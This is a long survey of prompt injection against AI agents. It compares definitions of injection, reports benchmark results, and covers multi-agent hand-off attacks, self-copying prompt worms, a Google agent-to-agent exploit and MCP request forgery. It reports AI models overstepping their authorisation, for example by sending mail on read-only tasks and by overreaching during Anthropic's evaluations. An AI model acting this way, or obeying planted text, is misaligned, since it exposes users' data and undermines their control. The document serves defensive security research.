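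The error doesn't fully explain what the models did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes their behavior, in a preliminary analysis, to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The models may have explained away signs that the systems were real. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the model does have access, the statement of fact is false and sets no boundary, but the instruction still applies.

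An attacker can also exploit an agent's persistence. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page* describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent in a mode that lets it choose and run tools without asking. The attack depended on a series of small decisions by the agent, which switched tools when one did not work, followed a redirect, unpacked a file and wrote a program to decode its contents. According to the article, each step was defensible, but "Nobody approved the chain." The attacker had designed the route, and the agent followed it because it kept trying to finish the summary. Whether this counts as injection depends on whether the agent treated something on the page as an instruction or only as an obstacle to the user's goal.

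### Retries, checks and limits

Software usually handles ordinary input errors by validating the input and trying again. It can check that Thursday is the 10th, query the calendar a second time or ask Bob to confirm. If the calendar tool returned the wrong day on 1% of calls, at random, two calls in a row would both be wrong in only one of 10,000 pairs.

Repetition works differently against an attacker. Suppose the assistant processes each email three times and does whatever at least two of the runs agree on. If a single run goes wrong in a particular way with probability p, and the runs are independent, the majority goes wrong with this probability:

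`P(majority wrong) = 3p² − 2p³`

Taking the majority result of three runs reduces a random error rate of 1% to about 0.03%, but it raises the success rate of an attack text that works 90% of the time to about 97%. Voting makes an outcome less likely if it occurs in fewer than half the runs and more likely if it occurs in more than half, and an attacker can search for a text that works more than half the time. Simply retrying whenever a task fails is even worse, because each new run gives the planted text another chance to work.

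Validation has a similar weakness, because the attacker can supply input that passes. A stranger's email address is still valid. If the assistant replies to the rival's message to ask whether 2.30 is right, the rival will say yes.

Limiting what the assistant is allowed to do after it reads outside text helps more against planted commands. Alice could require her own approval before it writes to any new address. Anthropic similarly warns developers in its documentation for the *Web fetch tool* that data could be stolen if Claude has the tool while it processes untrusted input alongside sensitive data. It advises them to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Such limits work even if nobody recognises an attack, so they also contain accidental commands and some overreach. Anthropic took the same approach to its own October findings. According to Rijo,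 it cut live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably caught such behaviour. It also began to change how it trains its models, which addresses the overreach itself.

Limiting the assistant's authority does little to prevent the false lunch time, because Alice wants the assistant to create the event. She needs to confirm the time through a channel that the rival doesn't control, such as the address she already has for Bob. If someone has taken over Bob's account, she will have to phone him instead.

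## Competing definitions of prompt injection

Alice's rival, posing as Bob's office, sent an email with a false time for a lunch, and Alice's assistant moved the lunch to that time. Under the usual definition, a prompt injection happens when a model follows an instruction hidden in data, so this email doesn't count because it contained only a false fact. In 2026 two researchers proposed judging instead whether the assistant's action fits the norms of its context, which would make the email count. Another 2026 definition concerns only secrets, and treats an agent as insecure if an injection makes it reveal something that an agent immune to injection would not have revealed. The choice of definition affects which attacks people design their filters, tests and proofs to cover.

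Four cases show where the definitions disagree:

- False approval: Alice has told her assistant to pay travel refunds once the department head has approved them. An employee emails a claim and writes that the head has approved it, but the head has never seen it.
- False time: the rival writes that lunch has moved to 2.30, and the assistant moves it.
- Meeting Reply: Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger's email doesn't ask for a meeting but contains an order to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys.
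- Reset Code: the same assistant also holds a private reset code from another task. A planted order makes it add the code to its reply.

The false approval adapts an example from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026). Meeting Reply and Reset Code come from Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026).

### Instructions hidden in data

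Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) state the usual view plainly in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, a paper on a filter for agents: "Instructions in the data should never be followed." They trust the prompt and distrust the data, and an attack succeeds if the model treats something in the data as an order instead of as material to work on. Zverev and colleagues built the same view into a model by giving words in data their own rotated embeddings.

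By this test, Meeting Reply and Reset Code are injections, because the assistant carried out an order from a stranger's email. The false approval and the false time are not injections, because each email only stated something untrue, and the assistant then did what Alice had told it to do with such information.

However, data often contains instructions the user wants the agent to follow. Wang and colleagues found this in a test email that listed someone's tasks for the week. Their filter therefore applies a weaker rule than "never". It reads the user's request as well as the data, and tries to remove only orders unrelated to the request.

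Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, make the point with a recipe. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, and the recipe gives an oven temperature, the agent should use that temperature. They conclude that an instruction in outside data is necessary for an indirect injection but not sufficient, and propose this definition:

`indirect injection = the instruction came from an unauthorised source AND the action does not serve the user's task`

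The recipe is not an injection under this definition, because heating the oven serves the user's task. The older definition, as the paper restates it in the same notation, also requires that the action not serve the user's task, so it would not count the recipe as an injection either. The example refutes the slogan about never following instructions, but not the more careful definition behind it.

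The requirement about the task also creates a gap. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe page that contains an instruction to pay for the ingredients with a particular card. They count this as a security violation because only the user should choose the card. But paying for the ingredients serves the user's task, so their own formula doesn't classify the instruction as an injection. The formula could also exclude any other altered-data attack that leaves the user's task intact.

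A few months later, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) dropped that requirement in *Position*. They define indirect injection as acting on a command from a source that has no authority to give one. This definition covers the planted card number and excludes the recipe, if asking the agent to follow a recipe counts as giving the recipe some authority. It is close to the idea of borrowed authority.

They also tried to show that nobody can recognise an injection from the requested action alone. One of them went through all 45 injected tasks in the AgentDojo and WASP test collections and proposed a legitimate reason for each. Moving $30,000 in instalments of less than $10,000 looks like money laundering, but a customer might do it to make a down payment without exceeding a daily transfer limit. Other reasons seem strained, such as forwarding a Facebook security code to a trusted partner, and all 45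 reasons depend on one person's judgement. The exercise is a good argument against filters that look only for dangerous actions, but a weaker one against the tests themselves, because in those tests only the attacker asked for the action.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian move further from the idea of hidden instructions. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting as well as the information. Each norm has five parameters. The table shows them for an email in which a patient describes a rash to a doctor, and for the refund.

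| Parameter | Question | The patient's email | The refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who starts the flow? | The patient | The employee who makes the claim |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The doctor | The payment system, and then the employee |
| Subject | Whose information or interests are at stake? | The patient's | The company's, since it pays |
| Information type | What kind of information or action is it? | Medical symptoms | Payment of a travel refund |
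| Transmission principle | On what condition is it allowed? | In confidence, for treatment | Only if the department head has approved it |

Suppose a patient's email goes to their employer by mistake. The sender, subject and type of information are the same, but the patient has good reason to object because the receiver is different. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) explains that changing any one of these factors can change the privacy people expect. Judging whether the email violates that expectation also requires information that isn't in the conversation, such as who the employer is.

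Nissenbaum's theory concerns flows of information, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend it to actions. They treat an agent's action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. The transmission principle becomes the user's delegation, which is what the user has allowed the agent to do and under what conditions. On this view, an injection is an action that violates the norms of its context.

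In the refund email, the employee gives a false value for the transmission principle. If the head had approved the claim, the payment would be appropriate and the email would contain the same words. A defence that stopped the assistant from relying on anything in the email would therefore block genuine claims too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests.

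Many older attacks fit the same description. Text that imitates a system label has a false sender, and text that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions has a false authorisation. The rival's email about lunch also has a false sender. If Bob mistypes the time, all five parameters are correct but the content is wrong, so the definition can distinguish his error from the rival's attack.

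It has more trouble if Bob lies about the time himself, because he is the real sender and Alice did let him choose the time. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian have a second stage for such cases, in which the agent asks whether the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user's interests and protects other people's. But the assistant would need some reason to doubt Bob before it could answer that.

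### Violations without an attacker

An agent can violate the norms of its context even when nobody is attacking it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two ways this can happen. In 300 invented conversations, a user let an agent handle certain requests from another person, without listing what it must not do. The other person then asked for something outside that permission. When this was the first request, the three models tested carried it out in 30% to 36% of cases. When it followed a series of ordinary requests, which gave the agent some idea of what the user meant, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

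The other test used 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests at once. The user had authorised one, such as creating a ticket, but not the other, which was to email someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

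One added sentence prevented most of the violations, which is useful to anyone who writes instructions for an assistant. The results also show that the definition is broad, because an honest colleague with two requests can cause the same kind of violation as a criminal. A company therefore could not learn how often it had been attacked by counting violations.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argued in *Position* that existing work applied the theory to language models without accepting its fundamental tenets, which could lead to wrong conclusions and flawed designs. Their criticism predates the work of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who move further from the original theory by extending it from information to actions. The original theory concerns who learns what, which is hardly the main problem when an injection makes an agent open a window. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also point out that reasonable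 people disagree about norms, but their experiments assume that each case has one right answer.

### The paired emails

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested whether defences built to detect or resist hidden instructions work against false claims about authority. They generated 4,200 pairs of realistic work emails, with the emails in each pair identical except for a single clause. In one pair, a colleague sends the user a supplier contract. One version adds that company rules already authorise the user's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other adds only that an automatic reply would be fine. Neither contains the typical wording of an attack.

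The researchers first ran all 8,400 emails through two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting injections. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that the classifier ranks a random email with a claim of authority above a random neutral one. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59, and guessing would score 0.5. Someone could probably train a classifier to notice claims of authority, but it still couldn't tell from the email alone whether a claim was true.

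They then gave the emails to an assistant that could send mail. In half the runs, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing, whatever the email claimed. In the other half, the user asked it to reply. The researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained to resist injections. The table shows how often each model sent mail.

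| User's request | Clause in the email | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Read only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The model with the extra training did much worse on the read-only requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught it to react to the usual form of an injection, or may have been designed for a simpler setting in which outside content never calls for action. In a separate test, both models had to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. The emails contained 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public contest. Neither model sent any mail, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

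In the paired emails, the false claim raised the rate of unauthorised mail by only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. The main failure was that both models went beyond a read-only request even when the email made no claim of authority. Their system prompt may have encouraged this, since it included an instruction to send mail directly whenever appropriate, without writing a draft or asking the user. Both models are also based on a 2024 version of Llama, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

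### Attacks on the context

A newer model did far better on the original emails but usually failed when the attacker could adapt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised it to send any email. The original emails succeeded 0.67% of the time. An automated attacker that revised its emails to make sending email seem appropriate succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios.

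The comparison favours the attacker, which knew the assistant's system prompt and could make up to 45 attempts in each scenario, whereas each original email was a single attempt. But repetition doesn't explain most of the difference, because the attacker's first email worked 61.4% of the time. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

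The researchers also tried to isolate the second stage of their account by limiting the attacker to arguments, such as that a delay might harm the user. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded in 79.0% of scenarios on GPT-5.2, but the researchers treat that figure as tentative because the attacker sometimes broke the limit by falsely claiming that an agreement existed. There is therefore much stronger evidence that false claims about authority can mislead an assistant than that honest-looking arguments can.

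These results count against filters that look for familiar attack wording, but they don't show that contextual integrity is the right definition. In successful runs, the assistant often treated a claim in a stranger's email as the user's permission, a mistake much like role confusion. A definition based on authority covers that mistake too, because the model gave the text authority that its author didn't have. Only a narrow definition that requires the planted text to be an order would exclude these attacks.

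### Why noninterference is too strict

Dongol sets aside the question of whether the model obeyed anyone and asks what the attacker learned. Computer security already has a strict standard for this, called noninterference, which dates from 1982. An agent meets it if nothing the attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. Let view(m, d) be what the attacker sees after sending message m to an agent that holds the user's data d. Noninterference requires the following for every message m and any two possible sets of data d and d′:

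`view(m, d) = view(m, d′)`

Let d be a calendar in which Alice is free on Thursday and d′ one in which she is busy. A client writes to ask for a meeting, and the assistant replies with Alice's availability, as she told it to. The reply is different for the two calendars, so the assistant fails the test even though nobody has attacked it. To pass, it would have to send the same reply whatever was in the calendar, which would make it useless for arranging meetings.

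The traditional way to loosen the standard is declassification, which uses a written policy listing what the program may release. A policy that listed the calendar but not the reset code would let the assistant do its job and still forbid it to send the code. But somebody has to write a policy for each task. Dongol also objects that such a policy describes what an agent may release, not what an injection adds.

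### Relative security

Dongol's alternative compares the real agent with a reference agent whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The two agents are otherwise identical, with the same starting data, plan and runtime monitor (the software that allows or denies each tool call). The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have.

A leak is a pair of possible secrets that the attacker can tell apart. The definition says that for any two sets of data d and d′:

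`if real(m, d) ≠ real(m, d′) for some message m, then reference(m′, d) ≠ reference(m′, d′) for some message m′`

Here real and reference stand for what the attacker sees from each agent. The message m′ may be different from m, as it is in Meeting Reply. The stranger's email contains an order to send the calendar, and the real agent obeys, so the stranger learns whether Thursday is free. The reference agent ignores the order, but it would have sent the same calendar in reply to a genuine meeting request. The injection gave the stranger nothing that a genuine request wouldn't have, so the agent is relatively secure.

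In Reset Code, suppose the calendar stays the same and the code is either 4821 or 7093. The real agent includes the code in its reply, so the stranger can tell which code it is. No email would make the reference agent send the code, because its plan never includes sending it. The real agent is therefore insecure.

Allowing a different message can make the definition too lenient. In an example adapted from Dongol, an agent is supposed to tell anyone who guesses a four-digit code whether the guess is right, but an injection makes it send the code itself. An attacker could also tell any two codes apart using the reference agent, by guessing one of them. The agent therefore counts as relatively secure, even though the injection reveals the code immediately and a single guess to the reference agent has only a one in 10,000 chance of being right.

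Dongol offers a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the choice of m′ may depend on m but not on the secret. The same guess must then be used for every secret, and a guess of 0000 doesn't distinguish 4821 from 7093, so the agent fails. Meeting Reply still passes because the same meeting request works for every calendar.

Because the definition is mathematical, a computer can check proofs about it. Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove or refute relative security for 25 small example agents, and prove a general theorem about a defence that withdraws risky tools as soon as untrusted text arrives. Benchmarks only test particular attacks, so they can't give that kind of guarantee.

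The guarantee has limits. A monitor that blocked every tool call would make any agent relatively secure, so someone has to check separately that the agent is still useful. The plan also serves as the release policy. If a badly written plan sends Alice's home address to everyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that gets the address reveals nothing new, and the agent still meets the definition. Dongol leaves the correctness of the planner out of scope.

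The definition also requires a plan that is fixed before the agent reads any untrusted content. The assistant that booked Alice's lunch had no such plan, because its model chose each call as it went along. Without a plan, there is no reference agent to compare the assistant with. Dongol also assumes that showing the user an answer has no effect that the attacker can see. EchoLeak, which leaked data through an image in Copilot's answer, violated that assumption.

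### Where the verdicts diverge

The table compares the definitions on the four cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't discuss Meeting Reply or Reset Code, but their five parameters are easy to apply to both.

| Case | Hidden instructions | Contextual integrity | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval | No injection | Violation, because the claimed approval is false | No leak, and outside the scope |
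| False time | No injection | Violation, because the claimed sender is false | No leak, and outside the scope |
| Meeting Reply | Injection | Violation, because nobody asked for a meeting | Secure |
| Reset Code | Injection | Violation, because the code is the wrong type of information | Insecure |

Reset Code is the only case in which all three find a fault. In Meeting Reply, they disagree about whether obeying a stranger matters if the stranger gains nothing. Alice might reasonably say that it does, because an assistant that obeys strangers will probably do so again when it has something more valuable to give away. Dongol's verdict doesn't contradict her, because it applies only to the order to send the calendar. Reset Code involves the same assistant with one more secret and a different order. Relative security is useful for measuring what an injection revealed in a particular setting,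 but it is a poor test of whether the model resists injections.

The false approval and the false time involve no leak. Dongol excludes attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, so that definition would not cover the calendar invitation that opened a victim's windows. Contextual integrity covers both that attack and the refund.

Calling the refund an injection has a drawback, though. Like the false lunch time, the email could also fool a person, and asking the department head would prevent the mistake in either case. Training a model to ignore orders from strangers wouldn't help, because the assistant never took an order from the employee. A definition based on authority separates such fraud from the failure peculiar to language models, but an organisation still has to protect itself against both.

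### Simple tasks

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that separating instructions from data is justified for simple uses. If Alice asks for a summary of an article, the assistant doesn't need anything in the article to decide what to do next, so a rule against following instructions in data doesn't make it less useful to her. Wang and colleagues report that their filter cut the average attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, while the agents' usefulness fell by about 1%. They excluded attacks that use heavy computation to find a text that works.

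Such results depend on the tasks in the tests. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after it has started. If the user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, for instance, the agent can plan in advance to read the file and then send the money. A defence can do well on such a task by ignoring every instruction the agent comes across while carrying it out.

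Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a message on a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. Two filters trained to detect injections could not distinguish the helpful instructions from the planted ones, and agents protected by them completed almost none of the tasks. Neither collection samples the tasks people really give agents, so the share of everyday tasks that count as simple remains unknown.

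How the user words the request also matters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided user tasks into three groups and tested ten defences with attacks that adapted to each one. "Book lunch with Bob on Thursday at 12.30" would be a fully specified task. "Book lunch at the time Bob suggested" names the action but leaves a detail to the email, and "do whatever Bob asks in his last email" leaves the action open as well. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the action open. The assistant can ignore every instruction in Bob's email and still complete the fully specified task. But it can't do "whatever Bob asks" without following his instructions, so a rule against following instructions in data would stop it from doing what the user asked.

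## Injected instructions passed between agents

Even if Alice avoids telling her assistant to do "whatever Bob asks", an assistant made up of several agents may have one agent pass another a request that is just as open. When one agent passes a task, result or instruction to another, this is called a hand-off. Google's Gemini relies on hand-offs, and Nassi and colleagues opened a victim's windows with text that its calendar sub-agent handed to the orchestrator.

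Hand-offs between agents create three risks. An agent with little access can steer one with more, an instruction can copy itself from agent to agent, and an agent that belongs to someone else can attack during a conversation. Researchers have demonstrated all three in test systems. Evidence from deployed systems is more limited, and the best of it concerns a Google code repository where a public agent could start a privileged one.

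### What a hand-off can lose

Suppose Alice's assistant has three agents. The inbox agent can only read mail. The calendar agent can create and change events and invite guests. An orchestrator talks to Alice and divides the work. Alice asks the orchestrator to check her mail for changes to this week's meetings and update her calendar.

1. The orchestrator asks the inbox agent to summarise recent mail about this week's meetings.
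2. The inbox agent reads an email from Bob, who wants to move lunch to 1 pm, and one from a stranger. The stranger's email contains an instruction to add an outside address to every meeting.
3. The inbox agent has no calendar tool, so it can't carry out the instruction. It mentions it in the summary, as something "the events team" needs.
4. The orchestrator reads the summary as a finding. It tells the calendar agent to move the lunch and add the address to every event.
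5. The calendar agent does both, and the stranger receives the details of all Alice's meetings.

| Text | Apparent author | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The email | A stranger | An order |
| The summary | The inbox agent | A report |
| The task for the calendar agent | The orchestrator | An order |

The calendar agent never sees the email, so nothing in its context connects the new address with a stranger. It doesn't see Alice's request either, so it can't notice that she asked only for changes to her meetings, not for new guests. The stranger's order also reached the orchestrator as part of a report, and the orchestrator then reissued it as an order with its own authority.

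Role labels can make this worse. In a common design, the orchestrator receives a sub-agent's answer as a tool result, which has no authority by default under OpenAI's ranking. The orchestrator then sends a task to the next agent as a user message, so the stranger's request within it has the same label that Alice's own words would have.

The inbox agent did nothing obviously wrong, since a good summary mentions what people have asked for. Training it to ignore orders in emails might not have helped, because it didn't follow the order. It would have helped more if the agent had written in its summary that an unknown sender had asked for the change.

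Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that a single agent can check a tool call against the material it came from, but this check is lost when one agent prepares the call and another runs it. A human who approves the work may not catch the problem either, because the approval screen may show what the first agent intends to do but not the tools that later agents will use. These points come from a list of 193 threats that the researchers drafted with generative AI and had experts review, so they are plausible weaknesses rather than measured ones.

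### Steering an agent with more access

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested attacks that work much like the one on Alice's calendar. They used several published frameworks to build teams of agents, then planted text in web pages and files to make the teams run malicious code. The text imitated the status reports and error messages that agents send each other. The agent that read the text could not run the code, but it passed the text on, and the orchestrator gave the code to an agent that could.

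With GPT-4o, the web attacks led the system to run the attacker's code in 58–90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran the code in every trial. The attacks also worked on teams whose agents resisted ordinary injections when tested individually, which is good evidence that a hand-off can add a weakness that none of the agents has alone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models.

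In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents that analysed company filings. The agents were an orchestrator, one agent each for retrieval, code, analysis and compliance, and one that wrote the output. The researchers prepared 50 attack texts of each kind and counted an attack as successful when the targeted agent did something outside its permitted role.

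- Attacks in tool results, such as a planted instruction in a retrieved document, succeeded 38–48% of the time.
- Attacks in messages between agents succeeded 26–36% of the time. Some messages imitated the format of a system message, and others were so long that they pushed the recipient's own instructions out of its context.
- Attacks on the orchestrator's decisions succeeded 24–32% of the time. They sent tasks to the wrong agent, corrupted the combined result or stopped a compromised job from ending.
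- Attacks typed in by the user succeeded 16–22% of the time.

The researchers tried each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported only the highest of the three rates. All three models date from 2024. The figures are more useful for comparing the routes than for estimating how often a current system would fail.

They also don't give the chance that one poisoned document gets all the way through the system. Suppose a document compromises the first agent 43% of the time, which is the average for tool results, and the compromised agent's message misleads the next agent 31% of the time, which is the average for messages:

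`P(both succeed) = 0.43 × 0.31 ≈ 0.13`

This assumes that the 31% counts only attempts in which the first agent was already compromised, which the descriptions of the attacks suggest but don't confirm. An attacker can also write one text for the whole route, as Triedman and colleagues did, and may then succeed much more often than 13% of the time.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, found a different kind of failure with a newer model, Gemma 4. In their system, a Researcher retrieved a document and summarised it, a Validator decided whether a task was safe, and an Executor carried it out. The document contained a forged approval, and the Validator was not told where the summary had come from. The researchers ran the test three times on 60 tasks, 24 of which were unsafe.

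The attack never got the Validator to approve an unsafe task, but the forged approval looked so suspicious to the Validator that it also blocked 59% of the safe tasks. The figure was 49% when the researchers switched on extra checks at the Executor, but those checks come after the Validator's decision, so the drop was probably due to chance.

### A public agent that could call a privileged one

Google keeps the Python version of its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, in a public repository. In 2026, Google used agents to help maintain that repository. When anyone proposed a code change, a triage agent read the proposal, labelled it and could post a comment. A second agent, based on Gemini, had wider powers and started only when someone with a trusted role in the project posted a comment that began with the agent's name.

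In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) noticed that the triage agent posted its comments from an ordinary user account with a collaborator's rights. A stranger could therefore write a proposal that made the triage agent post a comment calling the Gemini agent. Because the comment came from a collaborator's account, the software would start the Gemini agent with the stranger's instructions. Google had not designed these public comments to pass instructions between the agents.

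Lisichkin, a researcher at Pillar Security, tested the idea on a copy of the set-up. The triage agent at first ignored the planted instruction. Its system prompt included an instruction to apply the project's contribution guidelines, so he presented posting the comment as a routine step under those guidelines, and the agent posted it. The Gemini agent started and listed its tools in reply. A missing setting also let it run any command on the machine that hosted the job, where it could read the access token for the repository.

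That token couldn't change the code, but it could edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and post an approving review in the automation's name. In his demonstration, Lisichkin combined these powers to make it look as though a maintainer had asked for a review of a malicious change and Gemini had approved it. Google declined to pay a reward because a maintainer would still have had to merge the change, but it credited the report and hardened the repository.

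Lisichkin made the first report on 2 June and a second three days later, after Google had added two more agents. One analysed every issue that a member of the public opened. The other wrote a fix when a trusted person asked for one in a comment. The analysis agent also used the collaborator account, so a planted instruction could make it post a comment asking for a fix. Google had tried to restrict the fixing agent to two programs, but one of them can launch other programs.

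A video showed how text planted in an issue led to the theft of the account's long-lived token. Lisichkin could not tell whether the token could be used to write directly to the main code, and Google said code had to pass another import and review step anyway. By 2 July Google had removed the affected automation.

Pillar Security calls this the first practical, real-world case of one agent exploiting another in production. In *I'll just call you*, a poster presented at the DEF CON security conference, Lisichkin claims only that it is "one of the first documented" paths of this kind. His claim fits the evidence better. The weakness was in a live repository, and another researcher had already made the live triage agent post a harmless marker. But Lisichkin tested the step from the triage agent to the Gemini agent on his copy, and he did not put malicious code into Google's toolkit.

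### Instructions that copy themselves

An injection can spread like a computer worm if the agent that reads it copies it to where another agent will read it. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one that spread between email assistants, and named it Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm. The assistants stored incoming mail and consulted it when they drafted replies. A malicious email contained an instruction that made the model repeat it in a reply, along with personal data from the mailbox. The recipient's assistant stored that reply and could then include the instruction in the next reply it wrote. The researchers also hid the instruction in an image. They tested the worm in applications they had built themselves, running on models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, so it never spread among the public.

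In the same year, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* applied the idea to a team of agents working for one user. Their attack text had four parts: one overrode the agent's task, one gave each agent a job suited to its tools, one collected data as the text moved along, and one made the agent pass everything on. An agent that could read files might add their contents, and a later agent with internet access could send them out. The text spread even when the agents did not share all their messages.

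Whether such a text spreads widely depends on how many working copies each compromised agent produces. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for diseases. If each compromised agent sends its output to c others, and each of those has a probability p of being compromised and copying the text in turn, then:

`R = c × p`

Suppose every compromised assistant emails 20 people who also have assistants. If each email has a 10% chance (p) of compromising the recipient's assistant, each compromised assistant compromises two others on average (R = 2), and the tenth round of emails could compromise about 1,000 more. If p is 4%, R is 0.8, and an outbreak reaches an average of five mailboxes, including the first, before it dies out. A defence can therefore stop an epidemic without stopping every injection. The numbers in this example are invented, and no experiment described here measured R in real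 email traffic.

Getting an injected prompt to copy itself from agent to agent is also harder than using one to steer an agent. A worm spreads only if enough of its text survives to work on the next model, so a summary that shortens or rewords it may stop it. The stranger's request for Alice's meeting details was less fragile because only its meaning had to survive the inbox agent's summary.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, put three agents in a group chat and gave one of them a secret. In one case, an attack made that agent reveal the secret, but the other two did not repeat it. The test had only three to five runs with a small Llama model, so it is weak evidence about texts designed to spread.

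Slower forms of spread have received little attention. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concerned and the time scale of the attack, counting some papers more than once, for a total of 144 entries. Only nine entries concerned attacks that ran longer than one session and targeted coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem or governance.

### A hostile agent in conversation

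The agents on Alice's team all work for her, even if a stranger can mislead them. Her assistant may also deal with outside agents, such as a hotel's booking agent. Google's Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol is one standard for such contacts. According to PECB Insights, such protocols let systems delegate tasks to each other and keep track of context across interactions. An attacker in a conversation can therefore change tactics after each reply, whereas the text of a planted email is fixed.

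*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) is a benchmark in which a user's assistant talks to an outside service about travel, property or insurance, and the service hides attacks in plausible conversation. It has 12 user profiles and 864 attacks. Of these, 611 are privacy attacks, which try to obtain private information, and 253 are security attacks, which try to make the assistant misuse a tool or act against the user's preferences. Across seven models, the highest success rates were 88% for privacy attacks and 60% for security attacks. Stronger models tended to leak more.

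Some of these failures are not prompt injections under a definition based on authority. A booking agent might ask for Alice's medical history, and her assistant might supply it because the question seems relevant. The booking agent has given no order and claimed nobody else's authority. Contextual integrity describes the fault better, because medical details are the wrong type of information to give a hotel. The assistant can't avoid the problem by refusing all of the booking agent's requests, because it must share some of Alice's details to make a booking.

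A hostile agent can also ask another agent to take actions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this on a test system in *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2025). A financial assistant asked a hostile outside research agent for market news. Over several exchanges, the research agent obtained the assistant's instructions and conversation history and got the assistant to buy shares that the user hadn't ordered. Unit 42 didn't report a success rate.

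The attacker first has to get Alice's assistant to choose the hostile agent. In A2A, an agent advertises itself with a "card" that lists its name and abilities. Qiao and colleagues copied a flight-booking agent's card and changed one detail at a time to create a rival, then had GPT-4o and a Gemini model choose an agent for 106 bookings.

When the names differed, the models chose the agent with the shorter name 97% of the time. In about 90% of cases, they chose a card whose description was the same text pasted three times. They chose a description with a more positive tone about 98% of the time over a negative one, and 84% of the time when the two were closer in tone. The cards contained no injected instructions, so this is closer to advertising than to prompt injection. An assistant that picks its partners this way could still give Alice's travel details to whoever writes the most attractive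 card. A list of approved agents would prevent that, but it would also exclude new ones.

### Trust between agents connected by MCP

In October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin published an update on flaws in MCP servers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw after Mohiuddin told them about it: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin said that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings.

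The flaw is called server-side request forgery. An agent gives the server a web address, and the server contacts it without checking where it really leads. Someone who can steer the agent can make the server contact internal systems closed to outsiders. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. One checked the address against an approved list, but the other accepted any address.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all make the same mistake. The five fixes give this some support, but request forgery is an old flaw in web software, so finding it in a new kind of server isn't very surprising. The flaw also lies between an agent and a tool, so the fixes don't show that one agent can use it to steer another.

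Mohiuddin's argument about agents is in an Internet-Draft, a working document for internet standards. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes "protocol pivoting", in which an attacker moves from one agent standard to another:

1. An injected instruction enters something that an agent reads.
2. The agent uses an MCP tool on an internal service.
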